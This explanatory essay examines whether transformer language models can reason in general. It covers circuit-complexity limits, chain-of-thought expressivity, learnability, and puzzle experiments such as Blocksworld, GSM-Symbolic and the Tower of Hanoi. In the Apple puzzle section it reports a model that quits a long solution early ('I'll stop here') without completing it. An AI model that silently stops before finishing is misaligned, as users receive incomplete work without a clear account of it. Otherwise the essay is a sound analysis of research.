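Nostalgebraist's invented arithmetic would be a better test than any comparison of existing scores. A researcher could define a new operation, give the model worked examples and ask for further results. Knowledge of ordinary sums wouldn't help, so the model could succeed only by working out the rule. The test also needs human participants because, as one commenter pointed out, many people fail to infer such rules, which is why IQ tests include them.

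## What mathematical proofs say about transformers

Tests measure only existing models, but a mathematical proof can establish a limit for every transformer of a given kind. Computer scientists have proved many limits on transformers, and also that transformers can in principle compute anything a computer can. These results are compatible because some concern a single forward pass and others allow the model to write out its reasoning. Most of the proofs concern expressivity, meaning what a network design could compute with the best possible weights. Fewer concern learnability, meaning what training on realistic data leads a network to compute.

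### The limit on a single forward pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved the best-known limit on expressivity. They compared a forward pass to a circuit, a network of simple gates through which bits travel from input to output. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest chain of gates. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with that length (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ). These circuits may contain threshold gates, which output 1 if enough of their inputs are 1, for example at least four.

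One forward pass can provably solve only problems in TC⁰. A transformer has the same number of layers however long the input is, and each layer works on all positions at once. Attention takes weighted averages, which mostly means adding up many numbers, and threshold gates can do that in a fixed number of steps. A fixed number of gate layers can therefore imitate each transformer layer, and so the whole network.

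Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that, for an input of n tokens, each number inside the network has at most a fixed multiple of log n bits. If the multiple is one, that means about ten bits for a thousand tokens and twenty for a million. This is enough for one position to refer to another, but not enough to store a long input in a single number. Real models use 16 or 32 bits regardless of input length, so for very long inputs the assumption allows more precision than they have. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the limit on what transformers can compute holds even at precision far beyond anything practical.

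TC⁰ circuits can add, multiply, divide and sort, so the theorem can't be why a model fails to multiply two long numbers in one pass. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, planning in its general form lies outside TC⁰. Solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula probably lie outside this class too, but their exclusion depends on unproved conjectures about TC⁰.

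### Five objects and a long series of swaps

Suppose five objects stand in a row, A B C D E, and the task is to name their final order after a series of swaps. Swapping positions 1 and 2 gives B A C D E. Swapping 2 and 5 then gives B E C D A, and swapping 1 and 3 gives C E B D A. The sequence of swaps matters, so counting how often each one occurred isn't enough. If the row is just A B C, swapping 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives B C A, but the same two swaps in reverse give C A B.

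Merging the swaps in pairs is faster than following them one by one. Two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the positions, so a first round can merge the whole series in pairs, a second round can merge the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty, so the number of rounds does grow, but very slowly. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth that grows this slowly.

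In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the problem with five objects is among the hardest in NC¹. If fixed-depth TC⁰ circuits could solve it at every length, they could solve everything in NC¹. So unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, one forward pass cannot track the swaps at every length, whatever the weights. TC⁰ circuits can track any number of swaps among four objects, because rearrangements of four objects have a simpler structure.

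The theorem concerns series that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer might still solve such problems easily when the input is short. A "short" input could still be very long by everyday standards. A network with 100 layers that used four for each round of merging would have 25 rounds, enough for 33 million swaps. Nobody has shown that training would produce such a network, but the theorem doesn't explain why a model would lose track after thirty swaps.

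The assumption of a fixed number of layers may also be going out of date. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which usually means running the same layers several times before producing a token. If the number of repeats can grow with the length of the input, the network can add rounds of merging as needed, and the theorem no longer applies.

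### Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ are still unseparated

Complexity theorists generally believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. The question still appears to be open in December 2026, although AI systems settled several famous problems in the field during the autumn. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of AI-generated results in theoretical computer science, none with a title about this question. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that two algebraic classes, VP and VNP, are different. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the most important result of the year in his field, but adds that it provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which include TC⁰ and NC¹.

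Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), which is about the larger question of whether P equals NP, explains why such separations are hard to prove. Proving that P and NP differ would require showing that every possible set of neural-network weights, and every other efficient algorithm, fails at certain problems.

A few limits on a single pass have been proved without relying on a conjecture, including the limit on planning and one on computing permanents. The permanent of a square table of numbers is the sum of the products from every possible way to choose one number from each row with no two in the same column. In 1999 Eric Allender proved that permanents lie outside a strict version of TC⁰, and later proofs showed that transformers fall inside that version. So no transformer can compute permanents of every size in one pass. However, nobody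 knows an efficient way to compute large permanents, so this failure isn't evidence against general reasoning.

### What written steps add

The TC⁰ theorem doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output, a case Merrill and Sabharwal excluded. Writing helps a lot with the swaps, because the model can write down the new order after each one, and the next pass then needs only that order and the next swap. Five objects have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so there are only 1,200 cases for a pass to handle, however long the series is.

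*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports experiments on this problem and two others that seem to require many steps in sequence. Transformers computed the right function only when they wrote out intermediate steps. The paper also proves that a transformer with T written steps can imitate any circuit with T gates, even if its internal numbers have a fixed number of bits.

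How much do a given number of steps add? Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, answered this by comparing transformers with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. They proved that a transformer with t written steps can do whatever a Turing machine can do in t steps. Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate that transformer in roughly t² + n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The consequences depend on how t grows:

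- If t grows like log n, so that an input of a thousand tokens gets about ten steps, the gain is small at best. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that so few steps would help with.
- If t grows in proportion to n, the transformer can track the swaps, or anything else with a fixed number of possible states.
- If t grows like n², it can work out whether a network of one-way streets contains a route from one place to another.
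- If t can be any polynomial in n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually identify with efficient computation.

They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably impractical. Other proofs show that some problems need long chains of written steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed, for a simplified kind of attention, that the number of steps must grow in proportion to the length of the input even to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. That problem is in TC⁰, so the class is a rather optimistic estimate of what transformers can do without writing out steps.

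Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results also require somewhat idealised transformers. Each attention head must divide its attention equally among the best-matching positions and ignore all the others. To find out what the Turing machine last wrote at some point on its tape, the network has to match two numbers exactly. It turns each number into a direction in space and checks whether the two directions coincide. But the directions for 1,000 and 1,001 are so close that the network would have to tell 1 from 0.9999999999995, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot do. The proof avoids this by letting the precision grow with the length of the input and the chain. A real network might store positions in some other way, but the proof doesn't give one.

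Trained models do much worse than these theorems allow. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) tested twelve models on tasks that require tracking a changing state. On permutation tracking, a more general form of the swap problem, the models scored between 17% and 42% with written reasoning alone and between 76% and 94% with tools. Their unaided accuracy fell to half at depths between 19 and 31. Fine-tuning on solutions of ideal length added less than three percentage points, which Yiu takes as support for an architectural ceiling.

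That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the expressivity results, since a transformer that writes down each new order needs no more expressive power for the thousandth swap than for the first. Yiu's analysis of attention also depends on modelling assumptions, and the failure of one kind of fine-tuning doesn't show that all training would fail. In the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 usually completed far longer sequences. Keeping a total is easier than tracking permutations, but it also consists of repeatedly updating one state.

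### Computational universality

A system is computationally universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarises proofs that transformers with an unlimited chain of thought can imitate any Turing machine. In most of these proofs, the researchers choose the weights themselves.

Dale Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini used an existing model instead, in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024). They treated the text as a queue. The model reads a few symbols at the front and adds new ones at the back, and the window of text it can see moves forward. Such systems, called Lag systems, can be universal with the right rules. The researchers built one with 2,027 rules that imitates a universal Turing machine. They then wrote a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the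 model applied every rule correctly when it always chose the most probable token. Since any longer computation only repeats these rules, they concluded that the prompted model is a general-purpose computer.

The main assumption is unbounded memory, which is a standard idealisation, since every real computer has finite memory. The queue must be able to grow without limit while the window stays small, and something outside the network has to store the queue and move the window. The universal system is therefore the model together with some simple software. The model must also never make a mistake, which is why the proof depends on always choosing the most probable token.

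Researchers at Renmin University of China raise a related objection in a position paper. According to *ICML 2026 观点论文* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, they ask whether universality proofs concern one fixed model or a family of models that changes with the input, and they argue that the real limit is how the system manages its context. This is a fair question about Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, which uses a network with more precise numbers for longer inputs. It applies less to the Gemini result, which uses a single model with fixed weights but leaves context management to other software.

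Universality also doesn't establish that a system is a general reasoner. A home computer from the early 1980s would be universal if it had unlimited storage, but nobody thinks it reasons about unfamiliar problems, because someone has to write its programs. The Gemini proof shows that a language model can follow 2,027 rules that people worked out for it, but general reasoning requires working out what to do. The proof does refute the claim that no transformer-based system could carry out the computation that general reasoning requires. Any harness that lets a model run code also refutes that claim, more trivially, because the ordinary computer in the harness supplies whatever computing power the network lacks.

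### "Not general learners" and the limits on composing functions

In *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, Chen, Liang and Lin ask whether a transformer can act as a universal circuit, which carries out whatever operation its input describes. They prove that a transformer of polynomial size can't perform every operation even on fairly short inputs, and that one of fixed depth and limited precision can't faithfully execute every prompt above a certain complexity.

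Something like their first result has to be true, for much the same reason Goldfeder and colleagues gave about the brain, and in both cases the limit has little to do with reasoning. If a model's weights and prompt total B bits, they can select at most 2^B rules, and covering every yes-or-no rule on just 60 binary digits would take more than 10¹⁸ bits.

The second result is more relevant, but it seems not to apply once the model can write out intermediate steps. Evaluating a circuit described in the prompt is a problem in P, so by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem a transformer can do it with polynomially many written steps. Despite the word "learners" in the title, these proofs concern what transformers can express, not what they learn in training. Chen, Liang and Lin also show that such transformers can memorise a polynomial number of examples, and suggest that this partly explains the success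 of language models. That may be so, but the proof doesn't show that language models actually memorise their answers.

Other researchers have proved limits on composing functions, which means applying one function to the result of another. An example is finding Amy's father's mother in a text that lists everyone's father and mother. In a single attention layer, the final position has to collect everything it needs at once. It can look up Amy's father, but the second lookup depends on the result of the first, so it would need a compressed copy of the entire list of mothers, which takes about n log n bits for n people.

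Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou made this precise in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024). One layer must get some of these questions wrong if the list contains more bits than its attention heads can carry. With 32 heads, each passing on 128 numbers of 16 bits, the list exceeds that limit at about 5,300 people. A second layer solves the problem, because the first can find the father and the second his mother. In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Chen, Peng and Wu extended the argument to deeper networks. They proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that a transformer with L layers must become much wider as the input grows to compose L functions in sequence, whereas adding one more layer makes the task far easier.

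These proofs fit Greenblatt's finding that models failed to chain four facts without writing out the intermediate steps. They don't establish that the models failed for this reason, since the models have dozens of layers and should have room for more than four lookups. Writing down the father's name before looking for the mother also solves the problem.

### Why training may not find the right weights

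An expressivity proof can show that good weights exist without giving any reason to think training would find them. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this gap in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They point out that a model can't see enough representative examples in logic and mathematics, because there are too many combinations.

Abbe and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with loops. The input is a jumbled list of connections between points, which form either one large loop or two loops of half the size. A handful of connections looks much the same in both cases. To be sure of the answer, one has to follow at least half of the connections from point to point. They measure this difficulty with what they first called locality and now call globality. It is roughly the smallest number of input tokens that together provide any useful information about the answer, once the overall count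 of each token is known.

Training adjusts the network in small steps, each of which has to make the output slightly better. If a few tokens are enough to improve a guess, the network can begin with those and build on them. In the loop problem, no small group of tokens improves the guess, so nothing guides the first steps. Abbe and colleagues give experimental evidence, and a proof under additional assumptions, that transformers cannot learn such tasks efficiently from scratch.

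Letting the model write intermediate tokens doesn't help by itself. With an "agnostic scratchpad", training checks only the final answer. Almost no first step makes that answer easier to predict, so the model gets no indication of what to write. An "educated scratchpad" does help, because the training examples show the useful steps, such as moving from one point to the next around the loop, and each step depends on only a few tokens.

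A model trained this way may still fail on problems longer than those in its training data. Abbe and colleagues therefore propose an inductive scratchpad, in which the model learns to get from one state to the next while attending only to the question and the latest state. On some arithmetic tasks, this let models handle problems up to six times longer than those they were trained on.

The theorem is about a network that starts from random weights. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models also rewards right answers without prescribing the steps, but these models start from pretraining on text full of worked solutions. Some of their attempts therefore already contain useful steps, which reinforcement learning can make more common. The theorem becomes relevant again if a problem needs a kind of step that no text in the training data contains. Chollet and Byrnes expected language models to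 fail in roughly this situation, although the proof doesn't show how often it occurs.

A network can also do well on data like its training data without having learned the right function. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an earlier transformer, on small logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave some facts and if-then rules, and asked whether a statement followed from them. The researchers first constructed weights that would solve every puzzle, which showed that the network could represent a correct solution. After training, it was nearly perfect on new puzzles generated the same way as the training puzzles. It did far worse on puzzles that used the same logic but were generated by another method. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) describes its performance as falling to chance level.

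BERT had learned statistical shortcuts. For instance, a puzzle with more rules is more likely to have the answer "yes", because more rules let more statements follow. This is a property of logic puzzles in general, and Zhang and colleagues found it infeasible to remove all such patterns from the data at once. Their experiment used a network that answers immediately, so it doesn't show what would happen if a network wrote out intermediate steps first.

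### The case for exact learning

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind believe that the training objective itself leads to shortcuts. Ordinary statistical learning aims for a low average error on inputs like those in the training data. Exact learning, which Dana Angluin formalised in 1988, requires the right answer on every valid input. If a wrong answer counts as an error of 1, a model that reliably gets even one input wrong has an exact error of 1, however low its average error.

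The difference is largest when the difficult cases are rare. Suppose a rule has an exception when 30 particular binary digits are all 1. Only about one in a billion random examples would fall under the exception, so a model that had never learned it would have an almost perfect average score. The one-column carrying rule that Mistral and Gemma use is a milder case, since it gets most random sums right.

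György and colleagues prove that even very simple rules can cause this problem. One of their examples gives each yes-or-no feature a weight, adds the weights of the features marked "yes" and compares the total with a threshold. A statistical learner will fail to learn the exact rule unless someone tailors the learner and the data to the task or provides an extremely large number of examples. Some of their bounds apply to symmetric learners, which initially treat all input features alike, and these include transformers trained by the usual methods. A pretrained model that learns a new rule from its prompt is a different case, because its earlier training has already biased it toward some rules over others.

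György and colleagues conclude that developers should change their goal to exact learning, which they consider both necessary for general intelligence and possible. The argument for this goal is strongest in software, tax calculations and other work with clear rules, where a wrong answer can be expensive. Exact learning is less convincing as a condition for general reasoning, because people's results on Wason's card task suggest that they would fail it. György and colleagues grant that newer models often avoid the failures that researchers have reported, but doubt that the underlying problem has gone, since people keep finding similar failures.

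A system can also give only correct answers without having learned a rule exactly. If a harness returns only proofs that a proof checker accepts, the system may fail to answer, but it won't give an invalid proof. This works only where a checker exists.

### Recent work on barriers

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, collect the limits on depth and communication and add an argument about exactness. They argue that neural networks are good at approximating smooth functions, but that arithmetic and logic are full of sudden jumps. For example, changing 444 + 555 to 445 + 555 changes every digit of the answer, from 999 to 1000. They also warn that errors can compound. If a step introduces an error ε and each later step multiplies it by up to L, the error after k steps can be as large as L^k × ε. With L = 2 and ε = 0.001, the error can reach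 about 1 after ten steps.

That formula gives the largest possible error, not the expected one. Writing also interrupts the process, because the model has to produce whole tokens. If a pass assigns the digit 7 a probability of 90% and the software picks the most probable token, the next pass starts from an exact 7. Mistakes can still occur, but small inaccuracies don't build up from step to step the way the formula describes.

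The survey overstates some of the limits. It lists multi-digit addition among the things a fixed-depth transformer can't compute, yet addition is well inside TC⁰, and even very small transformers have learned to carry. It also cites low scores on hard mathematics, including Gemini 3 Pro's 23.44% on difficult contest problems. But Gemini 3 Pro writes long chains of reasoning, so limits on a single pass can't explain its score.

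A more promising explanation for failures on long problems is that models have trouble finding the earlier tokens they need, which may be far back in a long written computation. *Your Context Is Not an Array* (2024) presents evidence that transformers have trouble going to a given position in a text and do better when they can search for a distinctive label instead. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) cites this work, along with Abbe and colleagues' paper and the proofs about how many written steps a problem needs. If this explanation is right, the limit is at least partly contingent, since labels in the text can make the search easier without changing the network.

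The table lists the main theorems according to the part of a system that each one covers.

| Theorem | Covers | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022 | One pass | A transformer of fixed depth and limited precision solves only problems in TC⁰ | Short inputs, written steps, and whether TC⁰ equals NC¹ |
| Peng and colleagues; Chen, Peng and Wu | One pass | Composing many functions takes more layers or a much wider network | Whether real models fail for this reason |
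| Chen, Liang and Lin | Mainly one pass | No transformer of polynomial size can perform every operation | Operations with some structure, and long written reasoning |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023 | Written reasoning | Polynomially many steps give exactly the problems in P | Whether training finds the weights, and the cost of long chains |
| Schuurmans and colleagues | Written reasoning, with software that stores the text | A prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro can run any program, given unlimited memory | Whether a model can devise the program |
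| Abbe and colleagues | Training from random weights | Under additional assumptions, transformers can't efficiently learn tasks in which no few tokens help, unless they see useful steps | Training that starts from a pretrained model |
| György and colleagues | Training on examples | A low average error doesn't guarantee the exact rule, even for simple rules | Learning from a prompt, and systems that check their answers |

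## Failures on longer and reworded puzzles

In many of the experiments that people cite as evidence of a built-in limit, a model solves a small puzzle, then fails on a bigger or reworded version. Someone who understands long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, and someone who understands a puzzle can still solve it after the pieces are renamed. If a model can't, perhaps it never had the method and only matched the puzzle to others it had seen. But people who know a method also make slips when applying it hundreds of times, so a model that fails on a long puzzle may lack the method or may have slipped while using it.

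### Multiplication as a graph

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked language models to multiply numbers. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer.

To find out why, they drew each calculation as a graph, a diagram that links every intermediate result to the results it depends on. For 7 × 49, the graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the last digit is 3 and 6 carries. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and putting the 3 after it gives 343. The graph let the researchers grade each step of a model's written working separately and check whether the same step occurred in its training examples.

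Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed all the working. Continuing the training long after the scores had levelled off, at a cost of $90,000, made no difference.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of a problem to pieces from their training data. Their main evidence is that the steps leading to correct answers appeared much more often in that data than the steps leading to wrong ones. This evidence is partly circular, because the steps they searched for came from the model's own working. The training examples were correct, so a wrong step such as 7 × 8 = 54 can't match any of them, and neither can any later step that uses it. Wrong answers would therefore contain fewer familiar steps even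 if the model used the right method and made an arithmetic error.

Another finding is harder to dismiss. When the fine-tuned model correctly multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, its written steps contained at least one mistake 82.3% of the time, so the correct answers evidently didn't come from those steps.

The 59% is hard to interpret by itself. If a three-digit product takes about twenty small steps, a model that gets each step right 97.4% of the time will get 59% of the products right. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this kind of explanation for another task from *Faith and Fate*, in which models pick numbers from a list to get the largest sum without using any two neighbours. From 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4. Although the prompt spelled out a method, accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and the decline matched a formula for how small random errors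 accumulate.

### Blocksworld, plain and disguised

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues test planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. They also use a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but changes the words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and stacking it becomes "overcome". A program that works only from the rules would do equally well on both versions, but early language models failed almost completely on the disguised one.

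One complaint about the reworded puzzles was that the new words already have other meanings, so a model has to ignore nearly everything it has learned about attacking to use "attack" correctly. People would probably find this confusing too.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave both versions to OpenAI's o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Its score fell to 37.3% when they replaced the misleading words with random strings, which suggests that the words' English meanings were not the main obstacle. The same group had regarded earlier language models as "approximate retrievers", but in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) they described o1 as an approximate reasoner.

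Those problems had at most five blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks, and seven other kinds of planning problem, such as running elevators and pushing boxes through a maze. They wrote 360 new problems, disguised them with random strings, allowed no tools and checked every plan with a program. They later added models from 2026. The table gives the number of problems solved. The disguise does not affect Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

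| System | All 360, plain | All 360, disguised | 45 Blocksworld, plain | 45 Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 29 | 29 |

When the problems were disguised, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer of them, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often identified Blocksworld from the rules alone, so it may have used solutions from its training data. But it never identified four of the other kinds of problem, and on those it solved 134 disguised problems compared with 141 plain ones. Identifying an old puzzle from its structure after every name has changed is also close to the kind of abstraction that Chollet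 thinks deep learning does badly.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports another test, in which GPT-5.2 solved all 48 problems in a hard Blocksworld set, while two conventional planners with a five-minute limit solved 22 and 13. Conventional planners need far less hardware, however. Corrêa and colleagues ran theirs on a single processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory.

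### Changed names and irrelevant facts

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested smaller changes by turning school word problems from a popular test into templates and filling in new names and numbers. The reasoning stays the same, so a model that works out its answers should do about as well on every version. According to a summary of the results quoted in Marcus's *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, changing the names could alter scores by about 10%. The strongest models of the time lost only a few points.

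Adding irrelevant facts lowered accuracy more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted them. Across the whole set, additions like this lowered one small model's accuracy by more than 65 points and o1-preview's by 17.5.

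The mistake clearly comes from school problems, where nearly every number is there to be used. A model trained on thousands of them gets into the habit of using each number without checking whether it affects the count of kiwis, which is a failure of careful reasoning. Marcus concluded that nobody can build reliable agents on such a foundation. But the models all shared the same basic design, and a fixed limit on that design wouldn't explain why their drops in accuracy differed by a factor of almost four.

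### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known experiment of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the researchers avoided standard mathematics tests partly because they suspected contamination. People had scored higher on the 2025 edition of an American mathematics contest than on the 2024 edition, but models had scored lower, as one would expect if they had seen the older questions. The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could control:

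- In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks has to move from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help. No disk may rest on a smaller one.
- In Checkers Jumping, a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones swap places by sliding into the empty space or jumping over one checker of the other colour. With *n* of each colour this takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
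- Blocks World is another version of Blocksworld.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce long reasoning. On the easiest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Their accuracy fell to zero at a higher difficulty than the other models' did, but on the hardest puzzles both kinds scored zero.

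The reasoning models also used more tokens as puzzles got harder, until shortly before their accuracy collapsed, when they began to use fewer. They were still well within their token budget, so the researchers interpreted the drop as a limit on how far thinking time can help. The drop might also mean that the models had learned to stop early on tasks that looked hopeless or tedious, which different training could change.

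The most surprising result was that models did no better when the prompt included a solution method. For the Tower of Hanoi, the method determines every move, so a model only has to follow it. The lack of improvement is much less surprising for Checkers Jumping, where the method was to try moves and back up when they failed, which leaves nearly all the searching to the model.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment's design caused the collapse. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen later described it as a joke full of errors. One of its points was correct, though. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and the experiment counted these impossible puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them. They point out that the models mostly failed with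 three or more pairs, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings.

Lawsen's other main point was that long solutions run into output limits. At about 10 tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13, and Shojaee and colleagues have also removed the larger towers. But the models failed at eight disks, which take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. In a revised version of the reply, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40.

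Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and had trouble with only four disks. They usually made no illegal moves, but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

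Results on River Crossing changed once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini could solve the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes almost 200 crossings, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat. The larger puzzle is easy because one pair can stay with the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, while the smaller ones allow very few safe moves. Difficulty therefore depended more on how hard it was to find the next move than on the number of moves.

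Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Marcus, in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, answered that a model can copy such a program from the web without understanding the puzzle. He is right that a famous puzzle is a poor test of understanding, since its solution appears in many textbooks. He also counts the use of code as a success for systems that combine neural networks with symbolic methods.

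Marcus answered the objection that people also make mistakes on long puzzles by saying that we build computers to do what people can't, and that a calculator doesn't make arithmetical errors. That is a good reason to want more reliable systems, but it doesn't show that the models can't reason, since a person can slip at move 400 and still understand the puzzle. Lawrence Chan, who criticised the Apple paper in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, asked why anyone should judge the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with tools for running code. Shojaee and colleagues replied that tools raise scores without improving the reasoning they wanted to measure.

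### What a collapse on the Tower of Hanoi can reveal

To move *n* disks, one first moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 moves in all. If a model gets each move right with the same probability, and one wrong move spoils the solution, its chance of success falls very quickly:

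| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | less than one in a trillion | 4% |

A model that knew the method perfectly but made an average of one mistake per thousand moves would almost never solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 32,767 moves. Complete failure at that size is therefore hardly any evidence about reasoning, and the sudden drop in accuracy doesn't show that the model no longer understands the puzzle.

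But the collapse that Shojaee and colleagues observed was steeper than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means it succeeded 95% of the time, it got about 99.8% of moves right, and at that rate it would have solved eight disks about two times in three. It almost always failed with eight, so its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

They also found that Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. The best solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top 10 to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the solution for 10. Claude therefore failed earlier on the same sequence of moves. Two more disks at the bottom of the stack wouldn't make the early moves any harder for a person following the method.

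Shojaee and colleagues ruled out unlucky random choices of tokens as the explanation. When they made DeepSeek-R1 always write its most probable token, its accuracy collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. Small errors in the model's calculations could still be the cause, since they can make a wrong token the most probable one. *A model of errors in transformers* also tested the Tower of Hanoi, but it relabelled the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave a simple method in the prompt. Accuracy still collapsed, and the decline again fitted the accumulation of small errors.

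### A million moves without an error

If models fail on long puzzles because they have to work through a long text, they should stop failing when each move is a separate call. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, using the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, they gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return one move and the resulting position, which software passed to the next call.

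A model that is right 99.9% of the time would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row, so the researchers added voting. For each move, the software queried the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If mistakes are independent, a wrong answer that comes up once in a thousand tries will win the vote about once in a billion. The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, because they were more often wrong. The system solved the puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

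Before the main run, researchers measured how often various models got a single move wrong. The rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so the models could apply the rule about as well in a large puzzle if they didn't have to keep track of all the earlier moves. The basic design of the network stayed the same, so the collapse looks like a contingent limit rather than one built into that design. The result isn't evidence that the model can plan, because people supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

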